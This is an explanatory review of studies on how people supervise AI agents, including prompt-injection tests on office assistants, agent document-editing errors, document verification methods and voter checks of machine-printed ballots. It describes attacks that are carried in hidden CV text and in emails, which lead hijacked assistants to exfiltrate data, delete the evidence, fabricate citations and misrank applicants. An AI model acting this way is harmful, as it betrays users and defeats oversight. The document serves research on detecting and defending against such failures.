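Comparisons within the game are more useful because the conditions were the same for every type of threat. Players missed 11.7% of obviously destructive commands, such as one to delete everything on the computer, but 35% of commands that read files outside the agent's task, such as stored passwords for cloud services. Players most often missed `npm run analyze`, which runs whatever script the project has stored under the name "analyze". They approved it 64.7% of the time, although the history log just above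 the prompt showed that the script sent data to an outside server. They missed the game's three threats of this kind 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for other attempts to steal data or run hostile code.

In Wu and colleagues' test, the approver did better when it received evidence of a command's effects. Many of the game's players had similar evidence on the screen and approved the command anyway. The log showed the script as an ordinary line of history, without marking it as dangerous, whereas some of the 303 people in a test of hijacked office assistants received explicit warnings.

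## Supervising hijacked office assistants: a test with 303 people

Office assistants are AI agents that do routine desk work, such as answering email, comparing job applicants and booking travel. Their users mostly see results instead of commands, so they can catch a hijacked assistant only if a ranking, letter or price looks wrong. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested how often people notice and whether warnings help.

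The researchers built a simulated workplace called HAT-Lab and recruited 303 people through Prolific, a service that finds paid study participants. Almost nine in ten had a degree, and about four in ten worked in IT or other technical jobs. Each person completed three of nine tasks with an AI assistant, and every task contained an attack. Five of the attacks corrupted what the assistant read, three corrupted its memory or stored records, and one corrupted a tool it used. The assistants ran on GPT-4o, and 98.9% of attacks worked in trial runs with that model. GPT-4o is now an old model, but the study measures what people notice once an attack has worked.

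In one task, the participant asks the assistant to choose the best candidate from a set of CVs. One CV is a PDF with a layer of text that the assistant reads but the participant can't see. The hidden text is an instruction to credit the applicant with extensive experience in mathematics, which the job description lists as a priority. The assistant moves the applicant up the ranking and gives an ordinary-sounding reason. A participant could open the CV and check whether the visible text supported the claim about mathematics.

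In another task, the assistant reviews and answers email. One email contains instructions to collect personal details from the other emails, send them to the attacker, and then delete both that email and the assistant's reply. If the assistant obeys, a participant who looks through the mailbox afterwards finds neither message.

### Three kinds of warning

Each participant received one of three kinds of warning. Some saw a one-time notice about possible risks at the start. Others saw a persistent reminder, a small icon and warning next to every response. The rest received an interrupting alert, a dialog box that appeared when the assistant produced suspicious output and stopped the work until the participant acknowledged it. The test had no unwarned group, but the group with the one-time notice was close to one, because only 24% of them noticed it.

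The researchers asked participants whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable and, if so, what. People noticed something odd in 8.6% of tasks with the one-time notice, 20.0% with the reminder and 25.0% with the alert. The share who could say what was wrong was lower, at 2.7% with the notice and 17.2% with the alert.

The paper presents these figures as shares of users, but they appear to be shares of tasks, such as 47 of 549 tasks with the one-time notice. Of the 303 participants, 85 (28%) noticed something in at least one task. A person can find a letter odd and still send it, so none of these figures is a catch rate.

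### The cost of verifying

The alert helped much more in some tasks than in others. The table shows the share of people who sensed something odd in the four tasks that Li and colleagues cite as examples.

| Task | What the hijacked assistant did | One-time notice | Interrupting alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover letter | Spelled "University" as "Universität" | 6.3% | 40% |
| Web search | Stopped searching and made up its citations | 9.8% | 50% |
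| Travel | Added $10 to the price of a rival ride service | 7.9% | 15% |
| Mail | Sent out private details and deleted the evidence | 9.3% | 15% |

Li and colleagues explain the difference by how much effort verification takes. A person who stops to reread the cover letter can see the odd spelling, and a person who doubts a citation can click on it. The travel task takes more work, because a person has to look up the real price to see that the one shown is false. The mail task also takes effort, and the assistant has deleted the messages that would expose it, so even a person who takes the alert seriously and searches the mailbox may find nothing.

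The explanation is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Only about 20 people saw the alert in each task, so 40% is about eight people and 15% is about three. The researchers also didn't measure how long a check took.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, did record how long participants took. They gave 36 people six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied checks did not reveal, and participants knew that these checks covered only basic functions. Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 defects, or 39%. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they succeeded and 5.8 minutes where they failed. Some of the extra time went into repairing the code, so the difference overstates how much longer they spent checking.

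Much of the difficulty was in working out what to check. One program was supposed to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. Participants did some checking of their own in 65 of the 71 cases, but only 35 of these checks produced evidence of the defect, and in five of those the person didn't recognise it. In 79% of the failures, participants still rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

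One remedy is to make checking easier. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) designed a clearer display for an agent that answers questions by browsing the web. The display listed the task's requirements, marked each as met, unknown or contradicted, and linked each to the relevant screenshot. Twelve people each judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary record of the agent's steps. Half of the answers were wrong.

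With the new display, people who found an error did so in about 230 seconds instead of 271. Participants' overall accuracy barely changed, from 72.9% to 77.1%, or two more correct judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either display, and that the gain came entirely from rejecting fewer correct ones. When participants accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident with the new display, averaging 4.8 out of 7 instead of 3.6.

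The likely reason is that the researchers based the marks on the agent's own reasoning. If the agent wrongly concluded that it had met a requirement, the display showed a green tick. The new display made the agent's account quicker to read but gave people little new evidence about whether it was true.

### When a warning reassures

In HAT-Lab, people who missed the attack often said they trusted AI more after working with reminders or alerts. One participant wrote that the alert "improved my overall sense of safety". These participants probably took the warnings as a sign that a working safety system was protecting them.

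People who received the alert but noticed no attack rated the experience 4.59 out of 5 for pleasantness, while those who received it and noticed an attack rated it 3.96. Li and colleagues conclude that users value the interruption as a safeguard. But the alert had failed to help the people who gave the higher rating, so user satisfaction is a poor way to judge a warning.

The effect of a warning may also fade quickly. In some of Dissanayake and colleagues' tasks, the supplied checks failed visibly and a comment pointed out the problem. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came in the next task, but 1 of 11 when one sound task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so it only hints that a single good result can be enough to restore trust.

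### Problems with the HAT-Lab figures

The paper's description of its method puts 101 people in the group that saw the notice, 103 in the reminder group and 99 in the alert group, but its results give 183, 60 and 60. Only the second set fits the published percentages. Random assignment with equal odds would almost never produce groups that uneven, so the researchers may have formed them in some other way. If so, part of the difference between the warnings could come from differences between the people. The gap between the notice and the two stronger warnings is too large to be due to chance, but the gap between the reminder and the alert (36 of 180 tasks against 45 of 180) could be.

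The researchers used a generous measure of noticing, counting "Unsure" as well as "Yes". They also report no tasks without an attack, so the study has no false alarm rate. An alert may make people unsure about good work, which would raise the noticing rate without improving their judgement. The stricter measure offers some reassurance, as 69% of the reports of something odd correctly described the problem with the alert, compared with 31% with the notice. However, the alert may have helped people find that description by drawing attention to the suspicious output.

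In the paper's sample questionnaire, participants report whether they noticed anything, then read a description of the attack and rate how severe such an attack would be. If they filled it in between tasks, they knew to look for an attack in the next one, and the published detection rates are too high. The order of the questions also weakens the separate claim that people know which tasks are risky but fail to act on it. Participants gave the medical task the highest severity rating, 4.33 out of 5, and noticed only 7.3% of the attacks in it. But they gave that rating after reading about the attack, so it doesn't show what they knew while working.

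Other features of the study may have made the rates too low. The tutorial encouraged participants to focus on completing the task, and they had 20 to 25 minutes for all three tasks. They were also handling invented applicants and other people's email. An employee who will work with the chosen candidate has more reason to open the CV.

### Do experts do worse?

Li and colleagues report an "expert's paradox", in which technical professionals are easier to deceive because they trust the agent's process. Professionals noticed less than other participants with every kind of warning (6.8% against 9.6% with the notice, 18.4% against 21.5% with the reminder, and 22.2% against 26.5% with the alert). But if the two groups were equally perceptive, chance would still produce an overall gap this large about one time in six.

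In the most striking example, the assistant recommended a malicious software package. None of the professionals noticed, compared with 8.1% of the others. Those percentages are consistent with 0 of 22 people and 3 of 37. If being a professional made no difference, all three people who noticed would be in the larger group about 24% of the time. The paper has stronger statistical evidence that people with a master's degree or doctorate noticed less often than those with less education (4.6% against 10.7%), but an advanced degree is not the same as expertise in the task.

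Dissanayake and colleagues found the opposite for programming. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. These groups are small too, with only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, and participants rated their own skill. Still, the result makes sense because the hard part of the task is knowing what to test. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

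### An alert needs a detector

The most serious limitation is that the alert depended on some part of the system first recognising the assistant's output as suspicious. Li and colleagues don't explain how the system did this or how often it succeeded. Under silent compromise, the output may contain nothing a detector can recognise, in which case no alert appears.

Suppose the alert appeared in every attacked task in the study, and let *d* be the share of attacks that a real detector would recognise. If people who see no alert do as well as those who had the one-time notice, then

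share noticed = *d* × 25.0% + (1 − *d*) × 8.6%.

A detector that recognised one attack in five would bring the share to 11.9%, not much more than with the notice alone. The true figure could be lower, because people used to alerts may assume all is well when none appears.

Current detectors can do very badly on attacks that look like ordinary business. In a test in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026), two filters scored close to chance at distinguishing emails that falsely claimed the user's authorization from neutral emails.

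False alarms would weaken the alert further. Every HAT-Lab task contained an attack, so no participant worked through a series of harmless tasks, where any alert would have been false. In an office, attacks are rare, so most alerts would be false and people would learn to dismiss them. A permission prompt, or a label showing where each claim came from, needs no detector because it appears every time, though people can grow used to these as well.

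### Watching a web agent at work

A person can also watch an agent while it works and step in when it goes wrong. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this with agents that operate websites. The threat was dark patterns, page designs that manipulate visitors, such as a box already ticked to share their data. The agent can leave the box ticked and report that it has completed the task, even though no hidden instruction has hijacked it.

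The researchers built 16 mock websites with one dark pattern each. Twenty-two people, who didn't know what the study was about, each completed eight tasks on their own. For the other eight, they supervised OpenAI's agent Operator by watching a recording of its actions beside its written plan. They approved its work by letting the recording run and rejected it by skipping the task. About 11 people did each task in each condition.

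People avoided the manipulation 72% of the time on their own and 85% as supervisors, averaged over the 16 patterns. Avoidance rose from 33% to 80% for pre-ticked boxes, but fell from 40% to 25% for websites that misled visitors into thinking they had to register. The paper's text describes an improvement in 14 of the 16 tasks, but its table shows an improvement in 10, no change in four and a decline in two.

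Much of the improvement may be due to the agent. When Operator worked alone, it avoided 11 of the patterns and stopped to ask the user on the other five. Supervisors avoided the manipulation 98% of the time on those 11 patterns, but only 54% of the time on the five where Operator asked. People working by themselves did worse on those five, avoiding the manipulation 33% of the time.

Supervisors did better than people working alone, even though they didn't notice more manipulation. People reported no manipulation in 59% of answers when they worked alone and 66% when they supervised. Tang and colleagues found that supervisors often stopped a task because the agent had done something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them. This protected them from manipulations they hadn't seen. Stopping tasks for this reason would also interrupt some harmless ones,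 but every website contained a dark pattern, so this study couldn't measure a false alarm rate either.

Watching the agent also narrowed what people looked at. Several supervisors examined only the product the agent had selected or the one tab it had opened. One said of the alternatives, "I did not even see other ones." Thirteen of the 22 had to guess why the agent had made its choices. This risks common-cause failure, because the supervisor's view of the website depends on where the agent goes. A hijacked agent could open only the pages that make its choice look reasonable.

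## Finding errors that AI models leave in edited documents

AI models also damage documents by mistake. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Microsoft researchers Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) measured how much damage builds up when a person gives a model a long series of edits without checking the results in between. Their test, DELEGATE-52, covers 52 fields, including accounting, recipes, crystallography and sheet music.

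### An edit and its inverse

To score an edit, researchers usually need a correct version to compare it with, and writing correct versions for 52 fields would take a great deal of expert work. Laban and colleagues avoided this by choosing edits that a second edit can undo. One of their documents is the accounting ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit organisation. A test on it runs as follows:

1. The model receives the ledger and an instruction to split it into separate files by expense category.
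2. In a new session, with no memory of the first, the model receives those files and an instruction to merge them back into one ledger in date order.
3. A parser, a program written for that kind of document, converts the original ledger and the merged one into structured lists of their contents.
4. Another program compares the two lists and gives a score from 0 to 100%.

A perfect model would return the original ledger and score 100%. The parser makes the score reflect meaning instead of wording. In a recipe, for example, the score stays the same if 200 g of butter becomes 0.2 kg, but drops sharply if it becomes 800 g.

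Each run chained ten of these round trips, or 20 edits, on a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The model also received related documents that it didn't need, as often happens in an office.

The score covers a pair of edits, so it can't show which of the two caused the damage. It can also overrate a model that does only part of what the instruction asks, since a smaller change is easier to undo. An AI judge found such partial work in about 17% of the edits it reviewed.

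### How much the models lost

Laban and colleagues tested 19 models. The table gives the average scores of six of them.

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 73.3% | 64.1% |
| GPT 5 | 91.5% | 62.1% | 48.3% |
| GPT 4o | 45.6% | 18.8% | 14.7% |

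The three best models lost about 25% of the content on average, and the average loss across all 19 models was about 50%. Performance in a short trial poorly predicted performance in a long job. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after two edits, but Kimi K2.5 finished 16 points ahead.

Final scores were lower on longer documents. GPT 5.4 finished at 91.4% on documents of 1,000 tokens and 59.9% on documents of 10,000. Four OpenAI models finished about six points lower on average when they could read and write files and run code than when they had no tools.

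The main exception was Python programming, where 17 of the 19 models preserved the content. Laban and colleagues count a model as ready for delegated work in a field if it keeps at least 98% of the content after 20 edits. Gemini 3.1 Pro met that standard in 11 of the 52 fields.

In May 2026, after much discussion of the paper, the researchers published a clarification, Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*. It puts the loss at roughly 19–34% for strong models and under 1% on average for Python. The researchers describe DELEGATE-52 as a stress test and do not claim that it measures overall ability, task success or user satisfaction. They also do not argue against using AI at work. They add that commercial products can reduce the damage with repeated verification and software built for particular kinds of document. That is plausible,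 since the tools in their test were basic, but the clarification gives no measurements of how much such products help.

Newer models would probably do better. OpenAI's scores rose from 14.7% for GPT 4o to 71.5% for GPT 5.4, and only 16 months separate the versions tested. But in a different test from September 2026, newer systems still made changes that nobody requested. Wu and Wu (2026), in *The Last Mile Is the File*, gave 170 office editing tasks to three products, including OpenAI's Codex running a GPT-6 model. On the 50 easy tasks, Codex made every requested edit correctly, but in eight workbooks it also made a hidden worksheet visible. No product met all the requirements on any of the 50 hard tasks, which each involved a linked spreadsheet, presentation and text document. The files may still have been usable, because a single fault was enough to fail the automatic checks and no person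 judged whether the results were good enough to use.

### Why each step can look fine

If a document lost 25% of its content in 20 equal steps, the loss at each step would be

1 − 0.75^(1/20) = 0.014, or about 1.4%.

In a ledger of 200 entries, that is about three entries per edit, which a busy reader could easily overlook.

The actual losses were much less even. Laban and colleagues call a drop of at least 10 points in one round trip a critical failure, and these failures account for about 80% of all the damage. In other rounds, the models returned the document almost intact. A reviewer who finds no errors in the early work may therefore stop checking too soon. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, 6.5% of runs had a critical failure in the first round trip, and 38.1% had one by the tenth. A reviewer who inspected only the first round trip could have caught about one in six of those runs.

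How easy it is to notice a 10-point loss depends on the kind of damage. The weakest models mostly deleted content, which makes a document visibly shorter. For Claude 4.6 Opus and the smaller Sonnet, deletion accounted for only 22–27% of the damage. The rest was content that was still there but wrong, in a document of about the right length and layout.

Even a direct comparison can miss this kind of damage if it relies on general impressions. Laban and colleagues had GPT 5.4 rate how closely the returned documents matched the originals in meaning. Its ratings explained less than a quarter of the variation in the parsers' scores when the returned document and the original were similar in length. AI judges tended to rate damaged documents too highly because the documents looked so much like the originals.

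An edit can also be right in the place the user asked about and wrong elsewhere. *DocOps* (2026), another test of AI agents on office documents, found that the agents often made plausible local edits but lost track of the document as a whole. Wu and Wu give two examples from WorkBuddy, one of the products they tested. In one, it changed a rule so that a delay of 15 minutes or more counted as late, but the summary still listed a flight that was 15 minutes late as on time. In the other, it changed a payment deadline to 30 days after acceptance but dropped the condition that the invoice had to comply with the requirements. A reviewer who looked only for the new deadline would have missed the dropped condition.

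### How often people notice

DELEGATE-52 had no human reviewers, so it can't show how many of these errors people would have caught. There is little direct evidence from other studies. The programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment found and fixed 39% of the hidden defects in AI-written code. They could run the programs to test their suspicions, which a reader of a contract or a set of accounts usually can't do.

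*Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?* (2026) comes closer to ordinary document review. The researchers took 47 genuine documents from one volunteer and changed the identity details to create three fictitious loan applicants. AI tools can now rewrite selected text in a PDF while leaving the rest of the page unchanged, so the edit may leave no visible trace. Three experienced loan reviewers each examined one applicant's file without being told that the documents had been altered. For most of the altered documents, they raised no concern that they could support with evidence.

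When the reviewers did succeed, they did so by comparing facts that should agree rather than by spotting a flaw in the editing. Three reviewers are far too few to establish a catch rate, and the changes were deliberate forgeries, which may be easier or harder to notice than a model's accidental errors.

Fluent writing may make errors harder to find. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), participants revised 495 abstracts of scientific papers, some written by people and some by AI. Participants who had no information about the source changed the AI-written abstracts less. They were also more confident in their edits when an abstract read smoothly, whoever had written it. The study measured how much people edited, not whether they found errors, and participants with doctorates changed the AI-written abstracts more. Still, it suggests that smooth writing gives many readers less reason to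 stop and check, even when a figure is wrong.

### Comparing the document with its original

Several older methods check an edited document using a copy of the original and ordinary software, without relying on a sharp-eyed reader or a report from the AI.

The simplest method is version comparison, in which a program lists every line or cell that differs between the original and the edited document. If a user asked for one change and the list shows three, the other two need an explanation. Comparison is especially good at finding missing content, which is hard to notice in the new version alone. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system found 71 errors, and all the systems together found 93. In each of the seven that every system missed, Litvak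 had deleted information from the paper. A line-by-line comparison with the original would have listed each deletion.

The comparison has to cover formulas as well as displayed values. In one of Wu and Wu's tasks, WorkBuddy's operator reported that WorkBuddy had replaced a formula for an average with a fixed number. The number was correct that day but would not update when the underlying data changed. A program that compares formulas would show the replacement, which a comparison of displayed values would miss.

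Version comparison works less well when the edit reorganises the document. After a model splits a ledger into ten files, nearly every line has moved, and the list of differences may be too long to read. A control total is more useful here. It is a sum or count that the edit should not change, such as the number of entries in the ledger or the total amount spent. The company calculates it before and after the edit, and any difference means something has gone wrong.

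Wu and Wu's test includes a workbook that gives California's electricity figure for one month as 20,705,477 megawatt-hours when the correct figure is 20,075,477. Two neighbouring digits have changed places, which puts the total out by 630,000. The size of the difference is itself a clue. If the digits *a* and *b* swap places, the number changes by

(10*a* + *b*) − (10*b* + *a*) = 9 × (*a* − *b*),

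multiplied by 10, 100 or more depending on their position. A difference that divides exactly by nine, as 630,000 does, therefore suggests swapped digits, though one in nine unrelated differences will also divide by nine.

A control total can't detect errors that cancel out. If a model adds €500 to one supplier's payment and takes €500 from another's, the total is unchanged. Separate totals for each supplier would reveal the problem. A total of amounts also can't detect changes to names, dates or account numbers. Accountants sometimes add up the account numbers as well, a sum that is useful only as a check.

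Some parts of a document should not change, such as the signed terms of a contract or the raw records behind a report. A checksum is enough to check these parts. A program calculates this short code from the exact contents, and even one altered character will almost certainly produce a different code. But a checksum doesn't show what changed or whether it matters. Saving a file again can alter its hidden formatting data, so a checksum of the whole file may raise a false alarm when the text is intact. Calculating the checksum from the text or figures alone avoids this.

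A program can also test the document against rules that its contents must satisfy. In double-entry accounts, for example, debits must equal credits. A rule that no flight delayed by 15 minutes or more should appear as on time would have exposed the error in WorkBuddy's flight report. Rules can detect errors that were already in the original, which a comparison with the original can't, but somebody has to think of each rule and write it down. *DocOps* found a clear gap between the general check of rereading a file after an edit and the precise checks that particular documents require.

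Like any outside evidence, these checks work only if the agent can't alter the control totals or the saved original.

### Checking a random sample

When no program can tell whether an entry is right, a person has to compare it with its source, and there may be time for only a few. Suppose an AI has filled in a spreadsheet of 10,000 cells from paper invoices, and 40 of the cells are wrong. A clerk picks 300 cells at random and checks each against its invoice. The probability of finding at least one error is about

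1 − (1 − 40/10,000)^300 = 1 − 0.996^300 = 0.70, or 70%.

To raise it to 95%, the clerk would have to check more than 700 cells.

The calculated probability holds only if the clerk recognises every wrong cell in the sample. If the clerk recognises only half of them, it falls to about 45%. Even a perfect clerk finds only 1.2 errors on average in a sample of 300, which leaves nearly all the errors in place. The sample therefore protects the company only if finding one error leads to a much wider check.

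Finding no errors in a sample also doesn't rule out errors in the rest of the spreadsheet. If all 300 sampled cells are right, the clerk can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 1%, which still allows for up to about 100 wrong cells in the spreadsheet.

Sampling is better at catching the critical failures in DELEGATE-52 than isolated mistakes. If a failure has corrupted a tenth of the cells, a random sample of 30 will include at least one corrupted cell 96% of the time. Because such failures can come late, the clerk would need to sample again after each major edit, not only after the first few.

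A reviewer with some idea of where errors are likely can do better than chance. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this by having an AI model check short financial briefs, some of which contained one wrong figure. The model could look up only one line of one company's accounts. It chose the line with the error 32% of the time, compared with 15% for a random choice, and caught about a third of the errors. People may not do as well. A reviewer who always looks in the same places also becomes predictable, so an attacker could put the false figure somewhere else. The attacker can't plan around a random sample chosen after the AI has finished its work.

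Sampling and control totals each catch some errors that the other misses. If the 40 errors in the spreadsheet cancel out, the control total will match, but the clerk still has a 70% chance of finding at least one. If a single amount is wrong, the sample will miss it 97% of the time, but the control total will be off by the size of the error. Neither is likely to catch a single wrong bank account number, so the company still has to check account numbers against its supplier register.

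## Checking altered ballots: what an independent record adds

Comparing an edited document with its original works only if someone has kept the original. A voter who fills in a ballot by machine often has no original, because the choices exist only in the voter's head until the machine prints them. Election researchers have tested how often people notice when the machine prints different choices, with and without a written list of the ones they meant to make.

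### How a machine can misprint a vote

A ballot-marking device is a touchscreen computer that prints a voter's paper ballot. The voter chooses candidates on the screen, checks a summary and presses a button to print. The voter then usually carries the ballot to a scanner, which counts it and drops it into a ballot box. Wallach (2019), in *On the security of ballot marking devices*, credits the devices with offering large text, audio and several languages, and with stopping people from accidentally voting for too many candidates.

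Malicious software on a ballot-marking device could show the right names on the screen and print a wrong one, and an audit of the paper can't detect this. *Ballot-Marking Devices (BMDs) Cannot Assure the Will of the Voters* (Appel, DeMillo and Stark, 2020) describes the best available method, a risk-limiting audit. People read randomly chosen paper ballots until they have strong evidence that the reported winner won, or have read every ballot. With a winning margin of 1%, about 700 ballots are enough to confirm a correct result. If the scanners' count gave the wrong winner, an audit this strict has at least a 95% chance of correcting the result.

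Suppose a voter chooses Smith and the device prints Jones. The scanner counts a vote for Jones, and an auditor who reads the ballot also sees Jones. The count and the paper agree, but both are wrong. This is a common-cause failure, because the scanner and the auditor both depend on what the device printed. Only the voter knows the ballot should name Smith, so the human checkpoint comes when the voter can read the paper before scanning it.

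### What 241 voters noticed

Bernhard, McDonald and colleagues (2020), in *Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?*, set up mock polling stations in two public libraries in Ann Arbor, Michigan. They modified real voting machines, bought on eBay, to print ballots with one of the 13 contests wrong, while the summary on the screen was always correct. The 241 participants believed they were testing how easy a new machine was to use and voted in contests from the city's 2018 election. An observer noted who examined the printed ballot for at least two seconds.

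Nobody prompted the first 91 participants to check. About 40% of them looked at the ballot, and 6.6% (six people) told a poll worker that something was wrong. The table compares them with the groups that received help.

| Help that voters received | People | Looked at the ballot | Told a poll worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91 | 39.7% | 6.6% |
| A sign above the scanner | 30 | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| A reminder before voting | 30 | 46.7% | 6.7% |
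| After printing, a statement that the paper is the official record | 25 | 92.0% | 16.0% |
| After printing, a question about whether they had reviewed each selection | 31 | 38.7% | 12.9% |
| A list of candidates to vote for, plus the statement | 13 | 100% | 38.5% |
| A list of candidates to vote for, plus the question | 21 | 95.2% | 85.7% |

The sign and the early reminder had no measurable effect on reporting. A prompt after printing probably helped, since 8 of 56 people (14%) then reported the change, but chance could explain a difference of that size. Only the last group, which had both a list and the question, had a clearly higher reporting rate than people with no help, with 18 of 21 reporting the change. With so few people, the true rate could be anywhere from about 64% to 97%.

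Voters can look at a ballot without checking it. Of the 25 people who heard that the paper was the official record, 23 looked at it, but only four reported the change. When asked about reviewing each selection, one participant said, "I checked it on the screen, it better be right." This voter had checked the machine's own display of the vote instead of the official paper ballot.

The list also had to match how the person voted. Of the 34 people with a list, 26 followed it exactly, and 73% of them noticed the change to their ballot. The other eight voted for different candidates, several of them along party lines, and only one of them noticed.

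The researchers generated these lists at random, unlike the lists voters might bring from home. People told to choose unfamiliar names may check more carefully than people who vote as they please, so Bernhard and colleagues recommend personal lists only tentatively.

### People can detect changes but seldom look

In *Can Voters Detect Errors on Their Printed Ballots?*, Kortum, Byrne and colleagues (2022) got a very different result. They gave 64 people a list of candidates to vote for and told them to circle anything on the printed ballot that differed from the list. Across 1,440 contests, the participants missed three changes and raised one false alarm. The paper gives their accuracy as 99.8%, although four errors in 1,440 is closer to 99.7%.

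Accuracy overstates performance here, because most contests were unaltered and a person who circled nothing would have scored about 84%. Performance was still close to perfect by other measures. The design of the experiment implies that about 224 contests were wrong, so the catch rate was 221 out of 224, or 98.7%, and the false alarm rate was below 0.1%.

An earlier experiment helps to reconcile the two results. Kortum, Byrne and Whitmore (2020), in *Voter Verification of BMD Ballots Is a Two-Part Question*, gave all 108 participants a list but did not make checking the ballot their task. Only 25 of them (23.1%) examined it. Reminders made a large difference, with 44% of people looking when they received several reminders and 2% when they received none. Of the 25 who looked, 19 (76%) found at least one change. The overall catch rate is the product of the two shares:

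0.231 × 0.76 = 0.176, or 17.6%.

Kortum, Byrne and Whitmore conclude that the main problem is getting voters to look. That fits their data, but everyone in their experiment had a list. Bernhard and colleagues' results suggest that voters who look are much less likely to catch a change without one. Among people who received either of the two prompts after printing, 35 without a list looked at the ballot and eight reported the change. With a list, 33 looked and 23 reported it. If everyone who reported the change had looked, 23% of those who looked without a list caught it, compared with 70% of those who looked with one.

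The list is a reference record, a statement of what someone intended, made before the machine acted. It lets voters check the ballot against the list instead of relying on memory. Appel and colleagues argue that voters are cognitively unable to verify their ballots well. The 2022 experiment is good evidence against that claim for people who have a list and instructions to use it, but not for people who rely on memory.

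Careful comparison also takes longer than most voters spend. In the 2022 experiment, people took an average of 57 seconds to check five contests and 226 seconds to check 40, or between six and eleven seconds per contest. Appel's *Why voters should mark ballots by hand* describes a study at a real polling place where half the voters did not inspect their ballots. The other half spent an average of 3.9 seconds on 18 contests, or about a fifth of a second per contest.

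Observers in Georgia timed more than 4,000 voters on Election Day in 2020. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reports that 20% did not check their ballots, another 31% looked for less than a second, and only 19% looked for more than five seconds. Georgia's secretary of state, Brad Raffensperger, said the checking proved that the counted votes were the ones voters intended. But the observers measured only how long people looked, and nobody had altered the ballots to test whether voters would notice. There were no reports of misprinted ballots in that election.

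Some voters may see no reason to check. The Center for Civic Design's *How voters review and verify ballots* found that many people assumed the machine had already recorded their vote, or that it was "in the cloud", so the paper would have seemed like a receipt to them.

### How many complaints should raise an alarm

An attacker who wants to change the winner has to alter many ballots, so officials could discover the attack even if most affected voters miss the change. Bernhard and colleagues calculate how high the catch rate must be for officials to discover it. Let *n* be the number of ballots, *m* the winning margin as a share of those ballots, and *d* the catch rate, here the share of misprinted ballots that voters notice, report and correct. Officials act when the share of voters who complain exceeds *a*.

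1. Switching a vote from one candidate to the other changes the margin by two votes, so the attacker needs *n* × *m*/2 wrong ballots in the box.
2. Voters correct a share *d* of the misprints, so the attacker has to misprint more ballots to end up with enough, at least *n* × *m* / (2(1 − *d*)).
3. A share *d* of those misprints leads to complaints, so the share of all voters who complain is *m* × *d* / (2(1 − *d*)).
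4. Officials act if this share is greater than *a*, which means that *m* × *d* > 2*a* × (1 − *d*).

Collecting the terms in *d* gives the alarm condition:

*d* > 2*a* / (*m* + 2*a*).

Suppose the margin is 0.5% and officials would rerun the election if 1% of voters complained. The catch rate would have to exceed

2% / (0.5% + 2%) = 0.80, or 80%.

If complaints from 0.1% of voters were enough to start an investigation, it would have to exceed

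0.2% / (0.5% + 0.2%) = 0.29, or 29%.

In an election with 100,000 ballots, a 0.5% margin is 500 votes, so the attacker needs 250 wrong ballots in the box. At the unprompted catch rate of 6.6%, that takes about 268 misprints and produces about 18 complaints. At a catch rate of 80%, it takes 1,250 misprints and produces 1,000 complaints. Complaints rise steeply because the attacker must misprint another ballot for each one that is corrected.

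A lower threshold makes attacks easier to detect but causes more false alarms. Voters make mistakes on the screen and ask for new ballots even when the machines work properly, and an attacker could recruit people to complain falsely. Wallach considers an election with 200,000 ballots in which 1% of voters normally ask for a replacement. Officials would expect 2,000 requests, and 74 more would be statistically unusual. Those extra requests equal 0.037% of all ballots. With *a* set to 0.037% and a margin of 0.5%, the alarm condition requires a catch rate of only 13%, close to what the prompts after printing achieved.

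That calculation requires officials to know the normal rate precisely. If it were 1.1% instead of 1%, there would be 200 extra requests without any attack. Wallach accepts that nobody will know the real rate until more places use the devices. Even if officials knew the rate, chance alone would produce 74 extra requests in about one honest election in 20, so such a signal could justify an investigation but not a new election.

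Officials can also make detection easier by having fewer people use the devices. In Maryland, most voters mark their ballots by hand and 1.8% use a device. An attacker could misprint only that small group's ballots, and would have to misprint a large share of them to change the outcome. With the same 0.5% margin, a catch rate of 6.7% would be enough for 1% of device users to complain.

All these figures are for an attacker who chooses voters at random. Malicious software could instead target people who are less likely to notice a change, such as those who use the audio ballot because they can't see well. Detecting a targeted attack like this would require higher catch rates than the ones given here.

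### Software independence and the problem of proof

Rivest and Wack (2006) proposed a standard for voting systems called software independence. A system meets it if an unnoticed software fault can't cause an undetectable change in the election result. Rivest (2008), in *On the notion of 'software independence' in voting systems*, sums up the approach as "Verify the election results, not the voting system". A stronger form of the standard also requires that officials be able to correct the result without rerunning the election.

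A machine that stores votes only in its memory fails the test because a fault could alter the votes without leaving a trace. Hand-marked paper ballots pass because people can recount them if the scanner is faulty. Rivest also counts ballot-marking devices as software-independent, assuming that enough voters will notice and report misprints. The low catch rates in the ballot experiments cast doubt on that assumption.

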